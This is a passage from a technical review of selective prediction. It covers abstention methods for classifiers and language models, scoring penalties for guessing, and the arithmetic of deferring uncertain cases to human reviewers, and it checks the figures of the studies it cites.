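| Cats vs. Dogs | 95% | 1.62 | 1.91 | 1.92 |
| Cats vs. Dogs | 80% | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.55 |

SelectiveNet made fewer errors in almost every comparison. At 80% coverage on CIFAR-10, it made about 69 errors in 8,000 answers, against 84 for the softmax score, which is an 18% reduction but a difference of 15 images. Monte Carlo dropout did no better than softmax on CIFAR-10 or SVHN, despite its extra computation.

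SelectiveNet also works for regression, where there is no softmax score to threshold. On a small concrete-strength dataset, its squared error at 70% coverage was 27.9, against 33.7 for dropout. The paper's text gives a relative advantage of 26.81% to 30.48% on this task, but those figures are squared errors. The largest improvement in the table is 17%.

Because the target coverage c is part of the loss, each target needs its own network. Geifman and El-Yaniv also tested networks trained for one coverage with thresholds set for another. Here are some of the CIFAR-10 results, with the softmax score added for comparison.

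| | Risk at 70% coverage | Risk at 80% | Risk at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelectiveNet trained for 70% | 0.32 | 0.88 | 2.65 |
| SelectiveNet trained for 80% | 0.34 | 0.86 | 2.40 |
| SelectiveNet trained for 90% | 0.51 | 0.79 | 2.43 |
| Top softmax, ordinary training | 0.42 | 1.05 | 2.89 |

The network trained for the coverage being tested did best only at 70%. At 80% coverage the network trained for 90% did best, and at 90% the one trained for 80% did. Differences between networks trained for neighbouring coverages are about the size of the noise, and only large mismatches between training and test coverage clearly hurt performance. Most of the advantage over softmax therefore doesn't seem to come from concentrating training on the cases the network will answer, and its source remains unclear.

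In a plot of the learned features, Geifman and El-Yaniv found that SelectiveNet separated the classes of the images it rejected much less clearly than ordinary training did. They interpret this as the network not wasting capacity on those images. The model's tentative answers on deferred cases may therefore be worse than an ordinary classifier's, which matters if a person sees them.

### Adding an output for "abstain"

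Deep Gamblers, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2019, adds an output to the classifier that stands for abstaining. Training treats each case as a horse race. The network divides one unit of money among the classes and a reserve. Money on the true class pays o times the stake, the reserve comes back unchanged, and the rest is lost. The network learns to maximize the average logarithm of what it has left, which is the same as minimizing

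−log(s_y + s_abstain / o),

where s_y is the share on the true class and s_abstain is the reserve. A case with a large reserve has low confidence.

What would an ideal gambler do? Suppose the top class has posterior m, and the payoff o is more than 1 and at most 2, in which case it never pays to bet on a second class. If the gambler reserves x and bets the rest on the top class, the average logarithm is

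m · log(o − x(o − 1)) + (1 − m) · log x.

Setting the derivative to zero gives a reserve of x = (1 − m) · o / (o − 1), where m is the posterior. When m is below 1/o, x exceeds 1, so the gambler reserves everything. With o = 1.25 the cutoff is 0.80, which is Chow's rule with an abstention cost of 0.2. At the same o, a posterior of 0.90 gives a reserve of 0.50, and 0.99 gives 0.05.

Above the cutoff, the reserve always falls as m rises, so it puts cases in the same order as the top posterior. Below the cutoff, all cases tie. An ideal Deep Gambler therefore ranks cases no better than ideal posteriors do. If the method helps in practice, it must be because the extra output changes what the network learns.

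Pugnana and colleagues point out that o stays fixed throughout training, so nothing steers the reserve towards harder examples. Self-adaptive training, which Huang and colleagues proposed in 2020, tries to do this by gradually changing the training labels. For the first several passes through the data, the target for each image is its label. After that, each update mixes the old target with the network's current prediction:

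new target = γ · old target + (1 − γ) · prediction.

With γ = 0.9, if the network keeps giving an image labelled "cat" only a 0.2 probability of "cat", the target for "cat" falls from 1 to 0.48 after ten updates. If the probability is 0.95 instead, the target falls only to 0.97. The loss pushes up the abstain output with a weight of one minus the target, which is 0.52 for the first image and 0.03 for the second. The same mechanism softens wrong labels, since the network is trained less strongly to fit a label to which it keeps giving a low probability.

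### Whether the trained selector brings the gain

SelectiveNet's advantage over softmax didn't hold up in the next comparison. *Selective Classification via One-Sided Prediction* (2020) proposed a new method and measured each method's coverage at a fixed error rate.

| Test images | Target error | One-sided prediction | Top softmax | SelectiveNet | Deep Gamblers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2% | 80.6% | 75.1% | 73.0% | 74.2% |
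| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 74.0% | 67.2% | 64.5% | 66.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5% | 64.1% | 59.3% | 57.6% | 57.8% |
| SVHN | 2% | 95.8% | 95.7% | 93.5% | 94.8% |
| SVHN | 1% | 90.1% | 88.4% | 86.5% | 89.5% |
| SVHN | 0.5% | 82.4% | 77.3% | 79.2% | 81.6% |

On CIFAR-10 the plain softmax score beat both SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers at every target. On SVHN it beat SelectiveNet at two of the three targets but lost to Deep Gamblers at the two stricter ones. This wasn't a replication of the 2019 tests. In those tests the softmax score had an error of only 1.78% at 85% coverage of CIFAR-10, so the 2020 networks must have been weaker overall. Each paper also found its own method best, which is a reason to discount both.

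Training with SelectiveNet changes both the classifier and the score that ranks its answers. To separate the two effects, Feng and colleagues (2023) kept classifiers trained with SelectiveNet and with self-adaptive training, but ranked cases by the classifier's top softmax probability instead of the trained selection score. They reported that the softmax ranking was better by a significant margin at every coverage and on every dataset they tried, with no extra computation. Any gain from these methods therefore comes from a better classifier, since the trained selector makes the ranking worse.

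This fits the theory, because the best order for any fixed classifier ranks answers by their chance of being wrong, which the class probabilities already estimate. The selection head has to learn to estimate that chance again from the training images, and it has few mistakes to learn from because the network eventually classifies most of those images correctly. Feng and colleagues also added a loss term that penalizes spread-out class probabilities, because they suspected that the abstain output makes networks overfit the easier examples. They reported that this improved the results further.

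Pugnana and colleagues compared 18 methods on 44 datasets of images and tables, whereas earlier studies had used at most seven methods and ten datasets, mostly of images. The methods included SelectiveNet and self-adaptive training, each tested with its own score and with the softmax score. For each method, they set the threshold on held-out data to reach a target coverage. They then measured the selective error, whether the coverage held on new data, whether the method rejected one class more than others, and how it behaved on unfamiliar inputs.

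No method clearly outperformed the others, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. Some methods may still be slightly better, since a small advantage can fail to reach significance across such varied datasets. But a test of this size should have detected any advantage as large and general as the trained methods' original papers suggested. A designer who already has a classifier loses little by starting with its softmax score.

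Galil and colleagues compared 523 existing ImageNet classifiers in 2023. Rabanser and Papernot cite the study as finding that temperature scaling can improve selective prediction, while other researchers had argued that calibration may make it worse. Galil and colleagues prefer AUROC, the chance that a correct answer receives a higher confidence score than a wrong one, because a comparison based on AURC would favour more accurate models. But a model's AUROC can improve without any improvement in its risk-coverage curve.

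These comparisons all used networks that are small by current standards, but newer image experiments have given broadly similar results. In Rabanser and Papernot's 2025 tests of three network designs of different sizes on CIFAR-100, self-adaptive training narrowed the gap to the oracle only slightly, and less than ensembles did. An ensemble of five networks takes five times as much compute to train and run as a single network. That may be acceptable for a small image classifier but is hard to manage for a large language model, the focus of most recent work.

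### A penalty that makes guessing unprofitable

A language model can abstain by writing "I don't know", but the usual tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore has an expected score of 0.05, while abstaining scores zero. Kalai and colleagues argued in September 2025 that this scoring encourages models to make things up, and *Nature* published a version of their paper in April 2026.

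Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns one point and "I don't know" earns zero. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t).

Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. So answering has a positive expected score exactly when p is above t.

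| Threshold t | Deduction for a wrong answer | Expected score if p = 0.60 | Expected score if p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 9 | −3.00 | 0.50 |

The top row is ordinary scoring. This is Chow's rule with the costs written as points. A right answer costs −1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer t/(1 − t), so the extra cost of an abstention, as a fraction of the extra cost of an error, is

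1 / (1 + t/(1 − t)) = 1 − t.

Chow's rule answers when the chance of error is at most this fraction, which means when the confidence is at least t. (In the earlier formulas t was the largest acceptable chance of error. Here it is the smallest acceptable confidence.)

The rule determines when a model should answer but doesn't improve its estimate of p. As with Chow's threshold, an overconfident model answers too often. At t = 0.80, where a wrong answer loses 4 points, a model that is 85% confident but right 60% of the time averages 0.6 − 0.4 × 4 = −1 point per question, while abstaining scores zero.

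### Confidence read from a model's internal path

A language model's confidence on a multiple-choice question can come from the usual softmax score, which compares the probabilities of the letters A to D. In *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories*, Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026) looked for a better score in the computation that produces those probabilities.

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which adds vectors to a running total. Eusebi and colleagues recorded the vector that each layer's feed-forward network added at the end of the question, and joined these vectors end to end to form a path. They described each path with eleven measures per layer (two of which are numerically identical), such as the size of each step, how sharply the path turns and whether a step points towards the endpoint. One measure divides the straight-line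 distance covered so far by the length of the path up to that point. A path of three steps east and four north scores 5/7, or 0.71, and a path that returns to its start scores zero.

They then fitted a logistic regression to predict whether the answer is wrong from these measures and their products with the top softmax probability. The products let a sharp turn count more heavily as a sign of error when that probability is high than when it is low.

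The test covered nine models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and five sets of 10,000 questions. The regression was trained on 8,000 questions from each set and ranked the other 2,000. It had a lower AURC than the softmax score in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and question set, though the size of the gain varied widely.

| Model | Questions | AURC, top softmax | AURC, path measures |
|---|---|---|---|
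| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | MMLU (exam questions) | 0.505 | 0.287 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | HaluSum (choosing a summary) | 0.256 | 0.088 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | MMLU | 0.073 | 0.053 |
| DeepSeek, 67 billion | MMLU | 0.116 | 0.118 |

The gain was usually largest where the softmax score was worst. For Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters, the softmax curve had a spike at low coverage on every set of questions, which means some of the model's most confident answers were wrong. The path measures removed the spike, which helps anyone who wants to use only the most confident answers.

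The comparison is slightly uneven because the regression uses 8,000 labelled questions and the softmax score needs none. Eusebi and colleagues also tried a larger network that reads the model's complete internal state at every layer. The regression matched or beat this network in 24 of the 45 combinations, came within 0.02 of it in another 6, and trailed by more than that in the remaining 15. They fitted the regression separately for each model and each kind of question. When they tested it on a set of questions left out of the fitting, it beat softmax in only some cases. To use the regression, a hospital would need thousands of labelled questions of its own kind, and more each time it changed models.

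### Abstaining on scientific questions

Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, base confidence scores on evidence outside the model. A language model splits a scientific claim or question into conditions that would have to hold, and marks some as critical. A second, smaller model compares each condition with sentences from the evidence and estimates how strongly the best sentence supports it and how strongly another contradicts it. Fixed rules convert these estimates into an answer. The confidence score is the largest gap between support and contradiction among the critical conditions.

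One study tested six language models on PubMedQA, where the answers to biomedical questions are yes, no or maybe, and on SciFact, which asks whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient. The study concludes that abstention cuts error substantially at moderate coverage, often by half, but its PubMedQA figures show the opposite at the two coverages it reports.

| Language model | Error when it answers everything | Error at 90% coverage | Error at 80% coverage |
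|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-large | 44.0% | 45.1% | 46.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 51.5% | 54.2% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek chat | 56.0% | 57.5% | 59.0% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 60.0% | 63.3% | 61.9% |
| Mistral Large | 62.5% | 65.1% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.2 chat | 65.0% | 67.5% | 65.6% |

For all six models, abstaining on the least confident tenth or fifth of the questions raised the error rate on the questions answered. With Flan-T5, the 20 least confident of every 100 questions had about 7 errors (35%), while the other 80 had 37 errors (about 46%).

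The way the score combines conditions may be part of the reason. If one critical condition has a gap of 0.95 and another has 0.05, the confidence is 0.95, although half the support for the answer is missing. Skipping the split into conditions raised accuracy on PubMedQA from 35% to 55% with GPT-5.2 and from 37.5% to 55% with Mistral Large, so this first step of the pipeline also seems to hurt accuracy.

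The SciFact figures look better, with the error falling from about 60% to about 50% at 80% coverage, but the test has a problem. When Abdaljalil and colleagues switched off the evidence check, the system gave a noncommittal answer every time and scored 100% accuracy. When they forced it to give a definite answer every time, it scored 0%. Both results make sense only if "not enough information" was the correct answer to every claim they scored. They treat the extreme scores as a side effect of removing a component, but the ordinary scores aren't informative either, because a test with no supported or refuted claims can't show whether a system can tell the two apart.

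### Training a language model to rank its answers

Free-form answers have no option letters to compare, so a common approach is to have the model write a confidence after its answer. Luo and colleagues asked whether training can make these confidences rank answers well. They compared three rewards in reinforcement learning, where a model produces many answers, a program checks each one and assigns it a reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely.

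The correctness reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of the stated confidence. The calibration reward subtracts from this the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, so a right answer at 0.9 gets 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 and a wrong one at 0.9 gets −0.81. Luo and colleagues' own reward is based on AURC. It ranks the answers in a batch by stated confidence and gives each one its AURC weight, positive if the answer is right and negative if it is wrong. In a batch of five, the most confident answer gets +2.28 or −2.28, and the least confident gets only +0.20 or −0.20. Plain AURC would only penalize errors, and they added the positive half so that the model also learns from its correct answers.

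If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected reward is its weight times 2p − 1. With the other answers in the batch held fixed, a higher stated confidence therefore increases the expected reward whenever p is above ½, whether p is 0.55 or 0.95. The penalty rule gives the same incentive at t = 0.50, where a wrong answer loses as much reward as a right one gains. This incentive separates answers that are likely to be right from those that are not, but it is less suited to a user who needs answers that are 90% reliable.

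Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, was trained on questions that require combining several facts and tested on similar questions. Before this training, its area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) was 0.60.

| Reward | AURC | Accuracy on the most confident 10% | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.56 | 45.5% | 0.56 |
| Calibration | 0.51 | 53.5% | 0.05 |
| AURC-based | 0.44 | 66.0% | 0.24 |

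The calibration reward produced much better calibrated confidence, and the AURC-based reward produced a better ranking of answers by confidence. To check that the difference came from the confidence scores and not the answers, Luo and colleagues looked only at questions that all three models got right or all three got wrong. The correctness-trained model had an average stated confidence of 1.00 when right and 0.98 when wrong. The averages were 0.45 and 0.39 with the calibration reward, and 0.89 and 0.52 with the AURC-based reward.

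After training on mathematics, the advantage was smaller, with an AURC of 0.24 on similar problems against 0.26 for the calibration reward. On unfamiliar kinds of question, the correctness reward left the model worse than no training at all. After training on the fact-combining questions, its AURC was 0.47, against 0.44 for the untrained model, and after training on mathematics it was 0.53 against 0.49. With the AURC-based reward, the scores were 0.41 and 0.45 respectively.

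The hardest test evaluated the models trained on fact-combining questions on MedQA, a set of medical licensing exam questions. Each model was 57% to 59% accurate when it answered every question. Luo and colleagues set a target of 75% accuracy, chose a confidence threshold on 1,272 questions and applied it to another 1,273. The correctness-trained model couldn't reach the target at any threshold, because even its full-confidence answers were only 66.6% accurate. The calibration-trained model reached 81.0% on the first set but 72.2% on the second, at 1.4% coverage. The AURC-trained model reached 78.9% on both, at 3.0% coverage.

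Luo and colleagues say that only their method meets the target with reasonable coverage, but the percentages are based on very few answers. On the second set, the AURC-trained model answered about 38 questions and got 8 wrong, and the calibration-trained model answered about 18 and got 5 wrong. If the AURC-trained model's true accuracy were exactly 75%, it would still do at least this well about 36% of the time. The test therefore doesn't show whether either model is above or below the target.

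Under the penalty rule at t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so the AURC-trained model scores 30 − 24 = 6 on the same 1,273 questions and the calibration-trained model scores 13 − 15 = −2. A model with 58% accuracy that answers everything scores about −870. Nearly all of that difference comes from not answering, and a doctor would still have to answer the 1,235 questions that the AURC-trained model skipped.

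## The calculation when abstained cases go to a fallible person

If a person decides every case on which the model abstains, the pair's errors are the model's errors on the cases it answers plus the person's errors on the rest. As a share of all cases,

system risk = coverage × selective risk + (1 − coverage) × the person's error rate on deferred cases.

This calculation needs no assumptions about the model or the person. The last factor, which is easy to get wrong, is the person's error rate on the deferred cases. It can be far from their error rate on all cases because the model doesn't pick the deferred cases at random.

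### The 1,000 cases with a clerk added

In the worked example, the model answers 800 of 1,000 cheques with 35 expected errors and abstains on the 200 where its highest posterior is 0.60. Suppose a clerk who reads all 1,000 cheques gets 100 wrong, or 10%. If the same rate holds on the 200 deferred cheques, the clerk is expected to make 20 errors there. The expected total is then 55, less than half of the 115 expected if the model answers every cheque.

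But the clerk also finds the deferred cheques harder than the rest. Suppose the 100 errors fall like this:

| Model's highest posterior | Cases | Model's errors | Clerk's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 500 | 5 (1%) | 15 (3%) |
| 0.90 | 300 | 30 (10%) | 15 (5%) |
| 0.60 | 200 | 80 (40%) | 70 (35%) |
| All | 1,000 | 115 (11.5%) | 100 (10%) |

The clerk misreads 35% of the deferred cheques, which adds 70 errors to the model's 35 and brings the total to 105. That is 10 fewer than the model makes alone, 5 more than the clerk makes alone, and almost twice the forecast. The model's selective risk is 4.4%, as calculated, so the errors beyond the forecast come from the clerk.

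| Who decides | Coverage | Selective risk | Clerk's error rate on deferred cases | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model decides everything | 100% | 11.5% | – | 115 |
| Clerk gets the 200 hard cases | 80% | 4.4% | 35% | 105 |
| Clerk gets 200 of the middle cases | 80% | 11.9% | 5% | 105 |
| Clerk gets the middle and hard cases | 50% | 1.0% | 17% | 90 |
| Clerk decides everything | 0% | – | 10% | 100 |

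The second and third rows have the same coverage and the same system risk, but the third has nearly three times the selective risk. Sending the clerk 200 hard cheques replaces 80 errors with 70. Sending 200 from the middle group replaces 20 errors with 10, so the bank avoids 10 errors either way.

The identity has the same form as the average cost d(1 − Φ) + RΦ, but replaces the fixed d with the clerk's error rate on deferred cases, which is 35%, 17% or 10% depending on the bank's threshold.

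### The corrected threshold

For a single case, let s be the chance that the model's answer is wrong, h the chance that the person's answer is wrong, and v the cost of a review, measured as a fraction of the cost of an error. Answering costs s on average and deferring costs v + h. The bank should therefore defer when

s > v + h.

If h is the same for every case, this is Chow's rule with t = v + h. If h varies between cases, the threshold does too, and there may be no single cutoff on the model's confidence that gives the right decisions.

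For the hard cheques, s is 0.40 and h is 0.35, so deferral reduces the total loss only if reviewing a cheque counts as less than 0.05 of an error. At v = 0.06, deferring the 200 hard cheques gives a loss of 82, made up of 70 errors and reviewing time equivalent to 12 more, while letting the model guess gives a loss of 80. The middle group also has a margin of 0.05, so at this value of v the bank should let the model answer everything, even though the clerk is more accurate on half of the cheques.

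A planner who believes h is 0.10 everywhere will set the threshold at 0.16, defer the hard group and forecast a total cost of 35 + 20 + 12 = 67. The actual cost is 117, more than the 115 from never deferring.

People can also take only a limited number of cases. The pair's expected errors equal the model's expected errors alone minus the sum of s − h over the deferred cases, so if the clerks have room for 200 cheques, the best ones to send are the 200 with the largest s − h. These needn't be the ones the model is least sure about. Suppose the clerk misread 38% of the hard cheques instead of 35%. Sending a middle cheque would then reduce expected errors by 0.05, and sending a hard one by only 0.02, although the model is four times as likely to be wrong on the hard one. Ranking cases by the model's confidence alone would put the hard cheques first.

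The clerk's error rate may also depend on the workload. If a backlog pushed it above 40% on the hard cheques, the clerk and the model together would do worse than the model alone. The bank would have to compare whole workloads instead of deciding on each cheque separately, because deferring one cheque affects how well the clerk reads the others.

### Learning to defer

To apply the corrected rule, a designer needs an estimate of h for each case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed to get it by training the model on the output of the whole system, an approach they named learning to defer. Let g be 1 if the model defers a case and 0 if it answers. The training loss for that case is

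(1 − g) × (loss from the model's answer) + g × (loss from the person's answer).

The objective for ordinary training with a reject option has the same first term, but its second term has a constant penalty in place of the person's loss. Madras and colleagues proved that the two objectives are equivalent if the person has the same loss on every case. An expert who is never wrong meets this condition, and so does the planner's imagined clerk, who has a 10% chance of error on every cheque.

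Their example of a person who doesn't satisfy it is a doctor working with a model that detects melanoma. The model is poor at recognizing the non-pigmented kind, so it learns to abstain on cases that might be of that kind. If the doctor is even worse at recognizing them, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer. For an illness the doctor knows well, the model should defer even when it is fairly confident.

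Madras and colleagues tested the idea on health insurance data and on criminal records, which were used to predict reoffending. In one test, the researchers made the decision-maker unreliable for younger defendants by flipping 30% of its predictions for those below the average age. The model that learned to defer sent fewer of these defendants and more of the others to the decision-maker. The best versions were more accurate than either the decision-maker or an ordinary model alone, even though the decision-maker was less accurate overall than the ordinary model.

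However, the decision-maker in this experiment was not a person but a second neural network with one extra piece of information. For the criminal records, this was whether the defendant had gone on to reoffend violently, which reveals the correct answer whenever it is yes. The experiment shows that the method can find a weakness that follows a simple pattern, but it doesn't show how much a real judge would add.

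Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, used a simpler loss, which is 1 if the final answer is wrong, whoever gave it, and 0 otherwise. The average of this loss is the system risk. They proved that the best rule defers when the highest class posterior is no higher than the person's chance of being right, and otherwise predicts the class with that posterior. This is the corrected rule with v = 0. They note that a designer can add a penalty for each query.

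Like Bartlett and Wegkamp, Mozannar and Sontag replace this loss with a convex one for training. They add one output to the classifier, for "defer", and minimize

−log(p_y) − [1 if the person was right, otherwise 0] × log(p_defer),

where p_y is the softmax probability of the true class and p_defer that of the new output. Why does this lead to the right rule? Averaged over cases that look alike, each class has a weight equal to its posterior, and the "defer" output has a weight equal to the person's chance of being right. The loss is lowest when the outputs are proportional to these weights. For the hard cheques the weights are 0.60 for the top class and 0.65 for "defer", which become 0.36 and 0.39 once all the outputs add up to one, so the model defers. For the easiest cheques they are 0.99 and 0.97, so it answers.

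A designer could instead train two separate models, one that predicts the class and one that predicts whether the person will be right, and compare their confidence. Mozannar and Sontag point out that this also leads to the ideal rule if the data and the models are good enough. They argue that joint training helps a small model because it can concentrate on the cases the person finds hard. They tested this on CIFAR-10 with a simulated expert who recognized five of the ten classes perfectly and guessed on the rest. With only 2,000 training images, system accuracy was 70.1% with joint training and 62.3% with two separate models. With the full training set and various simulated experts, joint training was better by about one percentage point on average. In a test on hateful and offensive tweets, the two approaches were about equally accurate.

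That last test also showed that a classifier and an expert together can be less fair than either alone. The researchers measured the gap between how often tweets in African-American English were wrongly flagged and how often other tweets were. The gap was 0.226 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for a simulated expert who was equally accurate on both groups. When two separate models decided when to defer, the gap for the whole system was 0.449.

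### The labels that learning to defer needs

Both approaches need training cases that come with the true class and the person's answer. An ordinary training set has only the true class. A hospital with a million labelled scans would have to ask its doctors to read them again, without seeing the labels, to find out where they make mistakes.

Mozannar and Sontag therefore tried a cheaper version with real human answers. The CIFAR10H dataset has labels from about fifty crowdworkers for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. By drawing one of these labels at random, they simulated an average annotator, who was right 95.2% of the time overall but only 91.0% of the time on cats. They used half of these images to train a model that predicts when the annotator errs, then used its predictions to fill in the missing human answers for the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images.

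| Method | Coverage | Model's accuracy on answered images | System accuracy | Annotator's error rate on deferred images (from the identity) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training with filled-in answers | 51.7% | 99.2% | 96.3% | about 7% |
| Two separate models | 79.5% | 96.1% | 95.1% | about 9% |

The last column follows from the other three. The annotator's error rate is 4.8% over all images but about 7% or 9%, depending on the system, on the deferred ones, so the overall rate would again have given too optimistic a forecast. With two separate models, the system and annotator together were no more accurate than the annotator alone. Joint training improved accuracy by about one percentage point, although it sent nearly half of the images to the annotator.

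Filling in answers works only if human errors follow a pattern that the model can learn from a few thousand examples. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling decisions from many people, arguing that people tend to make similar mistakes. Pooling makes the data easier to collect, but a threshold based on the average clerk may be wrong for a particular clerk.

### When the pair can beat both of its members

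Suppose a person decides deferred cases as they would have decided them alone. The person and model together then differ from the person alone only on the cases the model answers, so the pair beats the person if the model makes fewer errors on those cases than the person would. The pair beats the model if the person makes fewer errors on the deferred cases than the model would, since the pair and the model differ only on those cases.

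In the example, the clerk makes fewer errors than the model on the deferred cheques (70 against 80), but would also have made fewer on the answered ones (30 against 35). The pair therefore makes fewer errors than the model alone but more than the clerk alone. If the bank also defers the middle group, the model keeps only the 500 easiest cheques, where it makes 5 errors and the clerk would make 15. Both conditions then hold, and the pair makes 90 errors.

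Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, reach equivalent conditions by a more general route. They study a person and an algorithm who both judge a two-class case, and any way of combining the two judgments into a final one. If the final judgment always matches theirs when they agree, the combination beats both members exactly when two conditions hold:

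- When the final judgment follows the person against the algorithm, the person is right more often than not.
- When it follows the algorithm against the person, the algorithm is right more often than not.

These conditions also apply to a deferring system, although Campagner and colleagues wrote them for combined judgments and contrast their approach with deferral. A deferring system's final answer always comes from either the model or the person, so it can't differ from both when they agree. Campagner and colleagues also prove that if one member of the pair is more accurate overall, only the condition about following the other one needs checking. The clerk is more accurate than the model, so the bank needs to check only the cheques that the model answers.

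Campagner and colleagues applied the conditions to seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI system's suggestion, and then gave a final diagnosis. In three, the final diagnoses were more accurate than both the clinicians' first diagnoses and the AI's suggestions. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and clinicians who overrode it were wrong more often than right. In a study of knee scans, for instance, clinicians kept their own diagnosis over the AI's 440 times and were right 202 times. The largest gain, about nine percentage points, came from a study of spinal X-rays with only 288 recorded decisions, a total that is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of seven doctors and twelve images.

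The published counts also show that human and machine errors can overlap strongly. In a study of 504 video clips of bowel lesions with a real AI tool, the clinicians' first diagnosis was wrong on 48% of the judgments where the tool was wrong and on 14% of those where it was right. Both were wrong on 13% of all judgments, about twice the share expected if their errors were unrelated. Even a perfect rule for choosing between them would have left those judgments wrong. In all seven studies, clinicians erred more often where the AI did, although the difference was only about one percentage point for the spinal X-rays. Five of the studies used a simulated AI, so the overlap in those studies partly reflects how the researchers chose the AI's mistakes.

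### Why comparing confidence isn't enough

Following whichever of the model and the person is more confident can be less accurate than following either one alone, even if both are perfectly calibrated. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved a more general result for problems with two classes in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*. Any fixed rule that turns the two stated probabilities into a decision will, in some situations, do worse than the less accurate of the two, unless it essentially always follows the same one.

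An invented example with 100 cases shows how this can happen.

| Cases | Model | Person | Answer of the more confident one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 80% sure, right | 80% sure, right | right |
| 15 | 80% sure, wrong | 60% sure, right | wrong |
| 15 | 60% sure, right | 80% sure, wrong | wrong |
| 10 | 60% sure, wrong | 60% sure, wrong | wrong |

The model is right on 60 of the 75 cases where it is 80% sure and on 15 of the 25 where it is 60% sure, so it is calibrated. The person has the same counts and is also calibrated. Each is right on 75 of the 100 cases, but the rule of following whichever is more confident is right on only 60, because the more confident one is wrong whenever they disagree.

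This is consistent with the corrected rule, in which s and h are chances of error given the same information about the case. In the table, a stated 80% is correct on average but no longer holds once the other party's answer is known. To learn how the two sets of errors are related, the designer needs decisions by both the model and the person on the same cases, which are the labels that learning to defer requires.

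### Certifying the whole system

To certify system risk, the bank needs a bound on selective risk and a bound on the clerk's error rate. The second bound has to be estimated from deferred cheques that the clerk read during normal work, with the usual time pressure and on-screen notice. A test on randomly chosen cheques would measure the clerk's 10% error rate on all cheques instead of the 35% rate on deferred ones. A separate test on deferred cheques could also give the wrong rate, because people may decide differently once they know that a model has abstained.

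Suppose the bank has all this for 1,000 cheques, with the threshold fixed in advance, and finds 35 errors in 800 model answers and 70 errors in 200 clerk readings. It can bound the two error rates separately, allowing each bound a 2.5% failure probability, for a total of at most 5%. The upper limits are then about 6.0% for the model and 42% for the clerk. If the bank treats the 80% coverage as exact, these limits give a system risk of at most 13.2%.

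Ignoring who made each error gives a simpler and tighter bound. The pair made 105 errors on 1,000 cheques, and the binomial upper bound on its error rate is about 12.2%. This is still above the model's own error rate of 11.5%, so 1,000 cheques aren't enough to show that the pair improves on the model. At the same observed error rate, the bank would need about 2,800.

If the bank instead assumed a 10% error rate for the clerk and allocated the whole 5% to the model's answers, it would get a limit of about 6.6%, although the true system risk is 10.5%. The statistics are correct, but the limit is valid only if the clerk's assumed error rate is.

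A certificate for the classifier and person together also holds only for a given threshold, because changing the threshold changes which cases the person sees and so the person's error rate. The person's answers can also be hard to check, because deferred cases are often the ones on which experts disagree. If the bank treats a second clerk's reading as the truth, both clerks may make the same mistake.

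### How READY qualifies a human-AI system

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a procedure for this, developed at Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. The framework, READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment), states the identity in terms of success instead of error. It uses half of the labelled cases to choose the confidence threshold that meets a target success rate with the least human review, then tests that threshold, unchanged, on the other half.

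If reviewers decided every deferred test case, each test case counts as a success or a failure of the whole system, and the procedure computes a lower binomial bound on the success rate. The system qualifies only if this bound reaches the target. If the reviewers' success rate comes from a separate study, Chatrath and colleagues recommend using a lower confidence bound on it instead of the estimate. To keep the overall confidence at 95%, the error probabilities of the two bounds would have to add up to 5%.

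Chatrath and colleagues tried the procedure on 750 audits of patient records. A typical question is whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Sixteen AI systems each looked up the evidence, gave a verdict and stated their confidence. No reviewers decided the deferred audits. Chatrath and colleagues instead assumed that reviewers would get 90% of them right, and reported how low that figure could fall before a system no longer qualified.

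Here are five of the results for a target of 76% success, on 375 test cases:

| System | Audits sent to review | Estimated success of the pair | Lower bound | Reviewer success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.4% | 83.9% | 80.7% | 69.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 41.6% | 79.6% | 76.4% | 89.0% |
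| GLM-5.2 | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | not even 100% is enough |

Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate on their own in the first half of the data (72.5% and 72.8%). GPT-5.4 needed a third more review because its stated confidence separated its right verdicts from its wrong ones less well. GLM-5.2 failed because it sent so few audits to review that even perfect reviewers couldn't raise the bound to the target.

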